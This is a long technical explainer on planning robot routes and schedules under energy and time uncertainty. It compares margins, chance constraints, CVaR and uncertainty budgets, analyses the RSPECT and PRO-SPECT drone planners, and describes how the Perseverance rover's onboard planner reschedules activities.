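In the two-route example, suppose the designers had seen only firm ground on Route A and left soft ground out of the set. Route A's worst case would then appear to be 60 Wh. With 100 Wh of usable energy, minimax would choose Route A and strand the vehicle on one trip in five. If the designers allowed for so much slip that Route A could take 200 Wh, the hard constraint would rule it out even with a 150 Wh battery.

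## Which planning rules lie between the average and the worst case?

A planner can guard against some bad outcomes and accept the risk of others. Four common rules for this are a fixed margin, a chance constraint, conditional value at risk and a budget of uncertainty. Each has a setting that the designer can move from the average towards the worst case. The rules differ in what the designer needs to know about the ground, and one may accept a route that another rejects.

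### Fixed margins

The simplest margin is a flat amount M. The planner allows a plan only if

mean energy + M ≤ usable energy

and then picks the allowed plan with the lowest mean. In the two-route example, with 100 Wh of usable energy, this never leads to Route B. If M is 12 Wh or less, the planner allows both routes and takes Route A for its lower mean. If M is between 12 and 24 Wh, it rejects Route B, which averages 88 Wh, but still allows Route A, which averages 76 Wh. Above 24 Wh it rejects both. The flat margin rules out the safe route first because it treats both routes as equally uncertain.

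A margin works better if it grows with the uncertainty of the plan. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation σ, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The planner then requires

mean energy + kσ ≤ usable energy

where a larger k means more caution. Route A takes 16 Wh less than its mean with probability 0.8 and 64 Wh more with probability 0.2, so σ = √(0.8 × 16² + 0.2 × 64²) = 32 Wh. For Route B, σ is 8/√12, or 2.3 Wh. With 100 Wh, Route A passes only if k is at most 0.75, while Route B passes for any k up to about 5.2.

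The risk of stranding depends on the shape of the energy distribution as well as on k. With k = 1.9, the budget for Route A would be about 137 Wh, and 20% of trips would exceed it because soft ground takes 140 Wh. If energy use followed a bell curve, about 3% of trips would exceed that budget.

Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by kσ or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). Route A reaches this limit at k = 2, where it equals 20%. To guarantee a risk of at most 2% without knowing the distribution, a planner needs k = 7. It would then budget 104 Wh for Route B and reject it, even though the route never needs more than 92 Wh.

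A planner that ranks plans by mean plus spread can also choose the worse plan. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two plans under four equally likely conditions. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse. A planner that minimises the mean plus the variance (σ²) still picks the second, which scores 3.44 against 3.75 because its costs vary less. Minimising the mean plus one standard deviation gives the same result.

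### What a margin costs a team of drones

*RSPECT* (Er, Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2025) uses flat margins to plan for drones that ride on ground vehicles and recharge there. Each drone takes off from its vehicle, visits some of the required points and lands back on the vehicle, which may have moved. In the simulations, a drone can fly for at most 600 s at a time.

RSPECT, a planner by Er and colleagues, adds one margin to the time of each flight and another to the ground vehicle's drive to the meeting point, because a drone that arrives first has to hover until the vehicle comes. Both totals must stay within the flight limit. Er and colleagues point out that this is worst-case planning with an uncertainty set of delays from zero up to the margin. To size the margin, they suggest estimating the longest detour a flight should be able to absorb and dividing it by the speed. At 10 m/s, a 1 km detour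 needs a margin of 100 s.

The margin added fairly little time to the missions in their simulations. With 100 points in a 4 km square, holding back up to 200 s, a third of the flight limit, lengthened the mission by at most 14% for a single drone and its ground vehicle, and by less than 5% for seven or more such teams. The drones made more, shorter flights, but each recharge took as long as the flight before it, so the recharges were shorter too.

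A rover with no charger on the way can't split its trip like this. If it holds back a third of its usable energy, it can't reach any goal that needs more than the other two-thirds.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly:

P(E(p, w) > usable energy) ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk of failure that the operators accept. With 100 Wh, Route B never fails, so it is allowed at any ε. Route A fails with a probability of 20%, so the planner takes Route B until ε reaches 20%, then switches to Route A and saves 12 Wh on average. With 90 Wh, a planner with ε below 20% leaves the vehicle where it is, as it would under the hard constraint.

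The constraint does not depend on how far a plan falls short. If soft ground on Route A took 1,400 Wh instead of 140 Wh, the risk would still be 20%. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that a plan exceeds with probability at most ε. A chance constraint is equivalent to requiring that the VaR not exceed the usable energy.

In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At ε = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises VaR picks the second. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. Stranding a rover that nobody can rescue is also a yes-or-no event.

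Because risk builds up over repeated trips, operators must also decide whether the limit applies to each trip or to the whole mission. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that any part of the mission fails. If 20 trips equally share a total risk of 2%, each trip can have a risk of only about 0.1%. Researchers have also used a chance constraint to plan for a solar rover on the Moon.

A planner can apply the constraint to a policy as well as to a fixed route. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues do this in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) for a drone that visits a list of points in order. At each point, the drone either flies on or meets a ground vehicle for a fresh battery, and it chooses between two speeds. The model tracks the battery level in steps and includes a failure state for running out of charge.

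Entering the failure state adds 1 to a separate cost, so the expected value of that cost equals the probability of running out of charge. A linear program, a standard optimisation method for linear costs and limits, then finds the policy with the shortest expected travel time that keeps this probability within the limit. The model adds no travel time for a failure, so without the limit, the policy with the shortest expected travel time could be one that runs out of charge early.

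The best policy under such a limit may choose at random between actions. In the two-route example, a planner with a 10% limit could toss a coin between the routes. The vehicle would then use 82 Wh on average and be stranded on 10% of trips. This saves energy on average compared with always taking Route B, but the vehicle still faces a 20% risk on each trip that takes Route A.

### Conditional value at risk

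Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which researchers have also tried in off-road driving tests, takes the size of bad outcomes into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is at least 20%, the worst fraction of Route A's trips includes every trip on soft ground, and trips on firm ground make up the rest:

CVaR of Route A = (0.2 × 140 + (α − 0.2) × 60) / α = 60 + 16/α

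For Route B it is 92 − 4α. The table gives values in Wh.

| Worst fraction averaged (α) | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 140 | 91.2 |
| 40% | 100 | 90.4 |
| 60% | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| 100% | 76 | 88 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean when α is 100% and approaches the worst case as α gets very small. A planner that minimises CVaR picks Route B until α reaches about 54%, then Route A. A planner that instead requires CVaR to stay within 100 Wh allows Route A from α = 40%.

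At α = 40%, half of the trips in the worst fraction use 140 Wh and half use 60 Wh. They average exactly 100 Wh, but half of them strand the vehicle. The spare energy on firm ground offsets the shortfall on soft ground, as it does in the overall mean. A CVaR limit with a large α therefore protects poorly against an empty battery.

CVaR is still stricter than a chance constraint with the same fraction, because the average over the worst 20% of outcomes cannot be lower than the threshold where that 20% begins. At 20%, Route A meets the chance constraint but not the CVaR limit. Rockafellar and Uryasev similarly note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that investment portfolios with low CVaR necessarily have low VaR.

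Their technique calculates VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time. It rests on this formula:

CVaR = min over t of [t + (1/α) × average of max(E − t, 0)]

For Route A with α = 40%, the best t is 60 Wh. Trips on firm ground do not exceed 60 Wh. Trips on soft ground, which have probability 0.2, exceed it by 80 Wh, so the average excess over all trips is 16 Wh. The result is 60 + 16/0.4 = 100 Wh. A planner can search over routes and values of t together, without first identifying the worst outcomes.

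CVaR also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone explain that the CVaR of a quantity, here energy use, equals its highest average over a set of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as estimated. With α = 40%, the factor is 2.5, so the probability of soft ground on Route A could be as high as 50%, and Route A would then average 100 Wh. A designer who suspects that soft ground is up to 2.5 times as likely as estimated could therefore choose α = 40%.

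Majumdar and Pavone warn that when a vehicle makes decisions in stages, a CVaR limit on the total cost may reject a plan at the start that it would accept at every point the vehicle could reach next. Suppose a trip has two equally likely first stages. After one, the total is certain to be 100 Wh. After the other, it is 120 Wh with probability 1/3 and 80 Wh with probability 2/3. With α = 2/3, CVaR is 100 Wh after either stage but 105 Wh at the start. A planner with a 100 Wh limit would therefore refuse a trip at the start that it would approve after either first stage. Applying CVaR at each step, working backwards from the end of the trip, avoids this inconsistency, but the final number is harder to interpret.

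### A budget of uncertainty

Chance constraints and CVaR both need probabilities. A budget of uncertainty, a method by Bertsimas and Sim, needs only a range for each leg of a route and a number Γ (gamma), the most legs that can go badly at once. If leg i takes c_i at best and c_i + d_i at worst, the planner budgets for

sum of all c_i + sum of the Γ largest d_i on the route

Each of the ten legs of Route A takes between 6 and 14 Wh. If the planner assumes that Γ legs take the maximum and the rest take the minimum, it budgets 60 + 8Γ Wh. This is 60 Wh when Γ = 0 and the full worst case of 140 Wh when Γ = 10. With 100 Wh available, the planner allows Route A if Γ is at most 5.

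The meaning of Γ depends on the baseline cost chosen for each segment. Tong and Simoni, who used this method among others for their delivery robots, start from the lowest cost observed on each segment. Dokka and Goerigk start from the midpoint of the range. For Route A the midpoint is 10 Wh per leg, so the budget becomes 100 + 4Γ, and the planner rejects the route once Γ reaches 1.

The planner cannot assign each leg a fixed energy use in advance, because whether a leg is among the Γ worst depends on the rest of the route. It instead uses a threshold π. For a given π, it assigns each leg c_i plus any part of d_i above π, and adds Γπ once to the route total. Suppose Γ is 1 and a route has two legs that could use an extra 8 Wh and 3 Wh. With π = 3, the planner adds 5 Wh for the first leg, nothing for the second and 3 Wh for Γπ. These add up to 8 Wh, the larger of the two extras, which is correct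 because only one leg counts as worst when Γ is 1.

Each leg now has a fixed weight, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find the best route for that π. The planner repeats the search with π at zero and at each value of d_i, and keeps the best result. According to Tong and Simoni, this takes at most n + 1 searches for n segments. The Chicago network that Dokka and Goerigk used has 1,308 segments, so it would need at most 1,309 searches.

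### Ten legs on one soil or several

The right value of Γ depends on whether the legs tend to go badly together. Suppose another route has ten legs, each of which is equally likely to take 4 Wh on good ground or 12 Wh on bad ground. With 100 Wh, the vehicle can finish if seven legs are bad, which takes 96 Wh, but not if eight are, which takes 104 Wh.

If the legs vary independently, the chance of at least eight bad legs is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. If one soil covers the whole route, the trip takes either 40 or 120 Wh, and the vehicle is stranded half the time.

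| Quantity | Legs independent | One soil throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean energy | 80 Wh | 80 Wh |
| Worst case | 120 Wh | 120 Wh |
| Worst case with at most seven bad legs (Γ = 7) | 96 Wh | 96 Wh |
| Standard deviation | 12.6 Wh | 40 Wh |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 101 Wh | 120 Wh |
| Chance of stranding | 5.5% | 50% |

The mean and the worst case are the same in both columns, as they were for Route A's ten legs, and so is the total under a budget of uncertainty. With Γ = 7, the planner would accept the route in both cases. The probability guarantees that usually come with a budget of uncertainty assume independent legs, so they do not hold when the whole route has one soil.

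The other measures distinguish the two cases only if the planner accounts for how the legs are related. If the legs are independent, their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of √(10 × 16) = 12.6 Wh. If all the legs share one soil, their standard deviations add instead, for a total of 40 Wh. A planner that wrongly assumed independence would put the 100 Wh limit 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and, using a bell curve, estimate the risk of exceeding it at about 6% when it was 50%.

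When only some legs share a soil, the risk of stranding lies between the risk for independent legs and the risk for a single shared soil. If the route crosses two soils that vary independently, each covering five legs, the vehicle gets stranded 25% of the time. With five soils of two legs each, it gets stranded 19% of the time. To keep the risk at or below 10%, the vehicle needs 96 Wh if the legs are independent and 120 Wh if they share one soil.

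Some planning studies include legs with related energy consumption in their tests. *Adaptive robust electric vehicle routing under energy consumption uncertainty* (2022) uses budgets of 6 and 12 for the energy consumption of electric vehicles and tests the routes on 1,000 simulated scenarios. In some scenarios, nearby roads have similar consumption. But consumption varies much less than on soft ground. In the other scenarios, it has a standard deviation of 10% or stays within 10% of the forecast.

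### A risk limit for a whole drone mission

PRO-SPECT, the planner by Fowler and colleagues, applies a joint chance constraint to the same kind of mission as RSPECT, with one drone and one ground vehicle. Er and Yazıcıoğlu worked on both planners. PRO-SPECT aims for a short expected mission time while limiting the probability that any flight, or any drive to a meeting point, takes longer than the flight limit to a permitted level.

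PRO-SPECT first finds a short route through all the points, then cuts it into tours, each a single flight between recharges. For each possible tour, it adds the means and variances of the travel times and uses a normal distribution to estimate the probability that the drone returns in time. It multiplies this by the corresponding probability for the ground vehicle. The product over all tours in a plan is the estimated probability that the mission succeeds.

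The planner finds the cuts and the take-off and landing places that make this product as high as possible, first for one tour, then for two, and so on, until a plan meets the permitted risk. It uses dynamic programming, building each plan by adding one tour to the best shorter plans. PRO-SPECT can allow more risk on a tour between distant points if the other tours take less, because it does not divide the risk among the tours beforehand. With a permitted risk of 10% and ten tours, equal shares would limit each tour to about 1%.

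Fowler and colleagues tested both planners on 10 random layouts for each of four sizes, from 25 to 100 points, and ran each plan 1,000 times with random travel times. The time per metre varied by up to 17% either side of its mean. RSPECT has no setting for risk, so they converted the permitted risk into a margin with a formula that gives a margin of zero when the permitted risk is 50%. The table shows the results for 100 points, with the margins calculated from their formula.

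| Permitted risk | RSPECT margin | RSPECT mission time | RSPECT failures | PRO-SPECT mission time | PRO-SPECT failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 s | 9,000 s | 0.1% | 8,400 s | 0.03% |
| 10% | 73 s | 8,800 s | 2.7% | 8,200 s | 0.6% |
| 20% | 56 s | 8,500 s | 13% | 8,200 s | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 s | 8,300 s | 90% | 8,100 s | 11% |

Across all sizes, PRO-SPECT's missions were up to about 10% shorter than RSPECT's. Average mission times varied about as much between layouts as between planners, so this advantage is less certain than the difference in failure rates.

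With no margin, RSPECT budgets for the mean flight time. If each tour then fails half the time, three or four tours are enough to produce its 90% failure rate. Operators of a real mission would hardly choose a zero margin, so this result doesn't show that margins in general are unsafe. With a margin of 87 s, RSPECT failed in about one run in a thousand and took 7% longer than PRO-SPECT. A margin of 89 s would cover the slowest flight the simulation allowed.

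A margin also helps only against the delays it covers. Fowler and colleagues shortened the planned flying range of an older planner, TERRA, to allow for the slowest travel times, but its missions still failed in 85% of runs at 100 points. Er and colleagues note that TERRA does not model take-off and landing, which may explain much of the failure rate. In these simulations, climbing to 100 m and coming down takes about 100 s of a 600 s flight.

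At 100 points, PRO-SPECT took about 2,800 to 3,300 s to compute its plans, or about 330 s when run in parallel, while RSPECT took half a second.

PRO-SPECT is quite conservative. With a permitted risk of 10%, it failed in 0.6% to 1.8% of runs, depending on the number of points. With a permitted risk of 50%, it failed in 3% to 11%. This is partly because it can reduce risk only by adding whole tours, and partly because it picks the safest plan for a given number of tours rather than the fastest. At 100 points, raising the permitted risk from 10% to 20% changed neither the failure rate nor the mission time, presumably because the number of tours stayed the same.

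Other planners with chance constraints also take less risk than their limits allow. *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025) sets a 2% limit per task on the probability that a mobile robot's battery falls below a minimum. Most tasks stayed well below this limit, but a few approached or exceeded it.

The uncertainty in these drone tests is in travel time, not soil. Travel times vary by at most 17% either side of the mean, while soft ground more than doubles the energy Route A needs. PRO-SPECT also assumes travel times on different stretches are independent, which suits a drone in gusty air better than a rover crossing a single dune field.

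Fowler and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation in which nearby places had similar wind. One of the ten simulated missions exceeded the flight limit, which matches the permitted risk of 10%, but with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. PRO-SPECT also revised its plan during these flights, so the result doesn't test the original plan alone.

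They expect that ignoring such similarity would tend to make their risk estimate conservative, because related delays increase the variance. The ten-leg example suggests otherwise. When the flight limit is above the mean, a larger variance usually makes a tour more likely to run late, so a planner that ignores the similarity underestimates that tour's risk. Similar wind across different tours has the opposite effect, because failures then tend to occur in the same missions. Which effect is larger depends on how far the wind or soil stays the same.

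## Can a vehicle that replans as it goes do without the margin?

A planner that fixes the whole route before departure has to reserve energy for bad ground on every trip, even those that turn out to be easy. A vehicle that can change its route on the way can drive far enough to find out what the ground is like and retreat if it is bad. It still needs spare energy for the retreat, but uses it only when the ground is bad.

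"Take Route A" is a fixed plan, which the vehicle follows regardless of what it meets. "Start along Route A, and if the wheels slip, go back and take Route B" is a policy, because the next action depends on what the vehicle measures.

### Turning back in the two-route example

Suppose the vehicle sets out on Route A with 100 Wh and measures its wheel slip as it goes. If the ground is soft, it has used 3 Wh by the time the slip makes this clear. It drives back to the start, which takes another 3 Wh if the return needs as much energy as the way out, and then takes Route B. The whole trip needs between 90 and 98 Wh, so the vehicle always arrives. On firm ground it keeps going and uses 60 Wh. The average is:

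0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 88) = 66.8 Wh

This is 9.2 Wh less than always taking Route A and 21.2 Wh less than always taking Route B, and the vehicle never strands.

The result depends on how early the vehicle recognises soft ground. If it has used x Wh by then, a trip can need up to 92 + 2x Wh. With 100 Wh available, it must recognise soft ground by the time it has used 4 Wh.

| Energy used before the vehicle recognises soft ground | Most energy a trip can need | Average energy | Chance of stranding |
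|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Wh | 94 Wh | 66.0 Wh | 0% |
| 3 Wh | 98 Wh | 66.8 Wh | 0% |
| 4 Wh | 100 Wh | 67.2 Wh | 0% |
| 5 Wh | 102 Wh | 67.6 Wh | 5% |
| 6 Wh | 104 Wh | 68.0 Wh | 10% |
| 8 Wh | 108 Wh | 68.8 Wh | 20% |

The 4 Wh mark is the point of no return, after which the remaining energy no longer guarantees a retreat to safety. On soft ground the vehicle reaches it less than 3% of the way along Route A. If the vehicle recognises the soil any later, a planner that requires a guarantee is back to the original choice and has to take Route B. A planner with a 2% chance constraint could allow a slightly later discovery, up to 4.4 Wh. As the discovery point moves from 4 to 8 Wh, average energy rises by only 1.6 Wh while the chance of stranding rises from zero to 20%, so the average barely reflects the danger.

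The policy also needs a larger battery than Route B. With 95 Wh of usable energy, Route B is still certain to succeed, but the policy of turning back after 3 Wh is not. With 100 Wh, a minimax planner would still reject the policy, because the policy's worst case is 98 Wh and Route B's is 92 Wh, but a planner that applies the hard constraint and then minimises average energy would choose it.

### Planning the retreat before setting out

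Recalculating the route on the way does not give the same protection as a policy worked out in advance. Suppose the vehicle recognises soft ground only after using 10 Wh. An expected-case planner starts on Route A, which takes 76 Wh on average, compared with 88 Wh for Route B. If the ground is soft, carrying on would take another 130 Wh, while going back to take Route B would take 98 Wh on average, so the planner turns the vehicle round. The vehicle has only 90 Wh left and the retreat needs at least 94 Wh, so it runs out of energy either way. A planner that had worked out the retreat before departure would have calculated that starting on Route A and turning back could take 112 Wh, and would have chosen Route B.

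A robust planner that compares only fixed routes has the opposite weakness. It sends the vehicle down Route B, where no measurement reveals the state of Route A. Replanning therefore can't detect when the shorter Route A is firm, which it is four times out of five.

Turning back works in the example because the first few metres of Route A have the same soil as the rest. If the ten legs varied independently, measuring the first would not help predict the other nine. A vehicle that found the first leg soft would then have only about a 2% chance of needing more than 100 Wh in total, so it should usually carry on. Similarity between legs, which makes a fixed plan riskier, also makes an early measurement more useful. Turning back gives much less protection on a route that starts firm and becomes soft halfway.

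The measurement also has to be reliable. If the slip readings don't show soft ground one time in ten, the vehicle continues into it on 2% of all trips.

### Contingent branches and the battery level

A contingent plan adds a few "if" branches to a fixed plan. The best place for a branch is often well before the plan would fail. In the example, Route A uses up a 100 Wh battery about 71% of the way along on soft ground. A branch at that point is useless because the vehicle has no energy left for the alternative. The branch has to come within the first 4 Wh of energy use.

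Planners can't simply put a branch everywhere. A route with ten places where the vehicle could find either firm or soft ground has 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories. A planner may add only the branches that help most, or calculate a complete policy.

The best branch also depends on the remaining energy. Suppose that the planner maximises the chance of arriving, breaking ties in favour of lower average energy use, and that the vehicle recognises soft ground after using 3 Wh. The table shows the best choice at the start for each amount of usable energy.

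| Usable energy | Best choice | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 Wh | Neither route can succeed | 0% |
| 60 to 90.5 Wh | Start on Route A, turn back if soft | 80% to 81% |
| 90.5 to 98 Wh | Route B | 81%, rising to 100% at 92 Wh |
| 98 Wh or more | Start on Route A, turn back if soft | 100% |

With little energy, Route A is the better gamble. With a little more, the vehicle can safely take Route B, but only without a detour. Above 98 Wh, it has enough energy to try Route A first. As in a consumption MDP, a few energy thresholds describe the whole policy.

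Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues use this property in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*. Their algorithm, HAO*, builds a graph in which each node represents a set of discrete facts, such as the vehicle's position, its finished tasks and what it knows about the soil. Each node also has a function that gives the value of the best continuation for every amount of remaining energy. When the vehicle in the example recognises soft ground, its chance of a successful retreat is zero with less than 87 Wh left, then rises steadily to 100% at 95 Wh.

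HAO* starts with an optimistic estimate of the value at each node. It follows the policy that currently seems best and works out how much energy the vehicle could have on reaching each node. It then picks an unexplored node, calculates the results of the possible actions there, and passes the corrected values back towards the start. This may make another policy look better, so the algorithm repeats these steps until the best policy has no unexplored nodes. No other policy can be better, because the first estimates were never too low.

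The search never examines situations that the vehicle cannot reach with its starting energy, so it saves the most work when energy is tight. The method assumes that energy only decreases. A vehicle that recharges can return to the same place with more energy, so it needs a different method, such as a consumption MDP.

Other planners respond to delays instead of soil conditions. PRO-SPECT revises a drone's plan in flight, and others compute recovery policies for solar rovers on the Moon.

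### What fixed schedules cost Curiosity

Mars rover teams have long changed routes in response to the terrain, but they do it from Earth, usually a day or more later. During Curiosity's Artist's Drive campaign in 2015, the team aimed for Logan Pass, where two rock formations meet. Gaines and colleagues report that excess slip kept the rover from getting there, so the team sent it to Marias Pass, where the same two formations meet.

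Within a single plan, the rover could not change its schedule. Operators sent it a master sequence, a list of commands that fixed when each block of activity started, when the rover slept and when it heated its motors. Each block, such as a drive or a set of photographs, included margin in case it ran long. Cleanup time after each block let the rover stop any activity still running before the next block began.

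The fixed times protected the plan against overruns. An activity that ran too long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, and the team then had to work out where the plan had failed. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, explain that operators set durations long enough that this happened in fewer than one plan in 100. In effect, they applied a 1% chance constraint to the whole plan. Such a failure was much milder than stranding, since the rover lost some activities and perhaps a day's work.

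This caution left Curiosity with spare time. One study found that the rover's blocks of activity ended more than 20% early on average, and *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, reports 28%. The rover then used energy waiting for the next fixed start time because its computer stayed on.

*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017), which covers three campaigns on Mount Sharp totalling 67 sols (Martian days), compares the resources that operators predicted with what the rover used. For single-sol plans, operators predicted 635 minutes of computer time and 2,438 Wh of energy. The rover used an estimated 611 minutes (4% less) and 2,216 Wh (9% less). Computer time fell short of its prediction by much less than the length of the activities did, as one would expect if the rover mostly stayed awake between them.

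The leftover energy and idle computer time could have supported an estimated 72 more hours of campaign work over 19 sols at Pahrump Hills, 62 over 24 sols at Artist's Drive, and 69 over 24 sols at Marias Pass, or 2.6 to 3.8 more hours of activity per sol.

Trimming the margin would not have produced all of that work. The study found that the largest obstacle in these campaigns was waiting for people on Earth to look at new data, choose targets and plan the next drive. Energy did not limit the team. On 41% of Curiosity's sols, the latest data arrived too late for the team to use in planning. The three campaigns also needed 13 sols of extra driving, partly because drives stopped early on difficult ground, which the margins in the schedule did not prevent.

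The study also leaves out campaigns built around drilling and sampling, which make different demands on time and energy.

### Sharing one margin between activities

A flexible schedule can protect against overruns with less margin, because time that one activity doesn't use is available to the next. Suppose a plan has four activities, and the duration of each has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If start times are fixed and operators want two standard deviations of margin for each activity, they have to add 20 minutes to each, or 80 minutes in total.

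If each activity can start when the one before it ends, only the total duration matters. When the four durations vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 10 × √4 = 20 minutes, so a margin of two standard deviations is 40 minutes. The flexible schedule needs half the margin for comparable protection.

This saving shrinks when the delays have a common cause. If a cold morning makes all four activities run late together, the standard deviations add up to 40 minutes and the plan needs the full 80 minutes again. Even then, a flexible schedule helps on good days, because the rover can sleep as soon as it finishes.

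### How Perseverance reschedules its day

The Mars rover Perseverance began using software called the Onboard Planner in regular operations on 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how the planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities really take. Operators still choose the activities and the limits on when each may happen.

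The software works as follows:

1. Operators send the rover a plan file with up to 100 activities. Each has a priority, a range of permitted start times and an expected duration. It may also have conditions, for instance that the rover takes certain photographs only after a drive has ended.
2. The scheduler takes the activity with the highest priority and finds the times that satisfy its conditions. It adds any heating that the motors or instruments need, then checks that the battery can support both the activity and the time the rover has to be awake.
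3. If everything fits, the scheduler places the activity and moves on to the next one in order of priority. It never goes back to move or remove an activity it has already placed.
4. A second program, the plan controller, starts the activities. If one ends early, the controller can bring the next one forward, or the rover can go to sleep sooner. If one runs long, or a motor is colder than predicted, the controller can delay the next activity and extend the heating.
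5. If an activity has waited too long, the controller rejects it, and the scheduler looks for another time. The scheduler also makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals while the rover is awake.

Calculating a schedule takes time, so the scheduler is not allowed to place new activities in a short window after the current moment. Otherwise, it could assign a start time that passes before the calculation finishes.

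A rover can turn saved time into saved energy by sleeping. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, even when it is doing nothing else. Most activities need the main computer on, so the rover naps during the day and recharges while it sleeps. When a drive ends early, the planner can start the next nap early. Under a master sequence, the rover would have stayed awake until the next scheduled time.

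Heating works in a similar way. Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before use, which takes longer in the cold of the morning. A fixed schedule assumes a cold day and starts heating early. The Onboard Planner can read the actual temperature, start later if the day is warm, and heat a part once for two activities that need it.

The conditions between activities act as simple contingent branches. Parjan and Gaines describe a test in which activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Engineers made A fail on purpose, and the scheduler dropped C. Activities D and E still ran, because D required only that C had finished or was not in the schedule. If D had required C to finish, one failure could have removed every later activity in the chain.

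The scheduler places activities one at a time because the rover's processor runs at only 133 MHz and has many other jobs. Unlike HAO*, it does not use probabilities or compare the expected value of different schedules. It can miss the best schedule because it doesn't undo an early placement, even if that placement blocks two later activities that together matter more.

Some future missions may need software that weighs the probability and value of each possible activity. Gaines, Chien and colleagues argue that this is true of a proposed lander for Europa, a moon of Jupiter. The lander would probably have to run for about 30 days on a fixed store of energy of uncertain size and be out of contact with Earth for half that time.

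### Forecasts and results

Before the planner went into regular use, the 2023 paper *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast that the planner could reduce energy use by up to 20%, and the sols needed for campaigns that combine driving with robotic-arm work by 25%. Later figures on the planner's performance measure different things.

JPL introduced the planner in stages. The first release kept activities in the same order but could close the gaps between them. The rover slept during the time this saved, keeping the energy for later sols. Parjan and Gaines report that in this early period, one drive went 70 m farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. They also report that 20% of the saved energy could not be stored because the battery had reached its charging limit.

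A later release let the rover use saved energy on the same sol. Operators can now mark some activities as optional, and the rover carries them out only if it has enough time and energy left. Atmospheric observations are well suited to being optional. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a film of dust devils that the rover recorded two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

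By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had created 10,688 schedules, about 16 per sol, and run 11,864 activities. The rover had driven 17.4 km under its control. These numbers show the software works reliably in daily use, but not how much it improved on the old method.

Chien also reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols up to September 2025. The rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities that operators had scheduled directly. The 7.7% is the better measure of the gain, although it doesn't measure how useful the added observations were. Since nearly every optional activity fit, operators seem to have still been too cautious, and the rover could probably have handled more. Waldram lists adding more optional activities as one way to use the energy that the planner saves.

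In Chien's view, a larger benefit comes from skipping recharge sols, on which the rover does little except refill its battery. If the rover ends each sol with more energy, it needs fewer recharge sols and finishes observation sequences that span many sols sooner. He does not say how many sols the planner has saved this way.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a paper found the planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. An overall gain above 10% is plausible alongside the 7.7% gain from optional activities, because the 7.7% excludes the benefits of avoided recharge sols and longer drives.

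Nobody has run a controlled comparison, because there is only one Perseverance and it can't repeat the same sols with the planner switched off. The terrain, season, scientific goals and other software all changed between the two periods. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe upgrades between September 2024 and December 2025 that improved the rover's navigation and let it drive with more tilt and slip. The sols in Chien's informal analysis fall within that period, so the longer drives may be due as much to better navigation as to better scheduling.

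Engineers have made a fairer comparison in simulation. Before the planner's launch, they reran real plans from sols 385 to 410, a period of fast driving, with the planner in control. Replaying the same sols removes differences in terrain and season, but the result depends on how well the simulation models temperature, power and the length of each activity.

### The margins that remain

The planner has moved much of the margin out of individual activities, but operators still keep energy and time in reserve. Waldram says they plan to keep the battery at or above 40% of its capacity. The predicted battery level determines how long a drive they can allow. The rover usually has more energy on Mars than predicted, so a drive can be longer, and the commands can still stop the drive if the charge drops too low.

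The models on the ground remain conservative too. They predict that the battery will drain further than it does, which makes it hard for operators to plan for the energy saved. The rover may even waste some of that energy, because when the battery is almost full, the planner keeps the computer on to avoid overcharging, which uses energy that could have gone to observations.

Some activities need a margin because their start times can shift very little. Chien explains that if an activity needs heating and can shift by less than 15 minutes, the ground software adds a small helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The rover wakes earlier and keeps its heaters on longer, but the activity is more likely to start on time. Operators can also set a cut-off for earlier activities so that they don't delay a drive past its latest permitted start time.

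Margins can affect the quality of data from SHERLOC, an instrument that searches for organic molecules. Under fixed schedules, cautious heating often left it warmer than ideal. Chien says that the planner can start heating later on a warm day and measure as soon as the instrument is ready. Waldram adds that SHERLOC has a narrow permitted temperature range and does not tolerate flexible heating well. The planner can therefore reduce SHERLOC's margin only up to a point.

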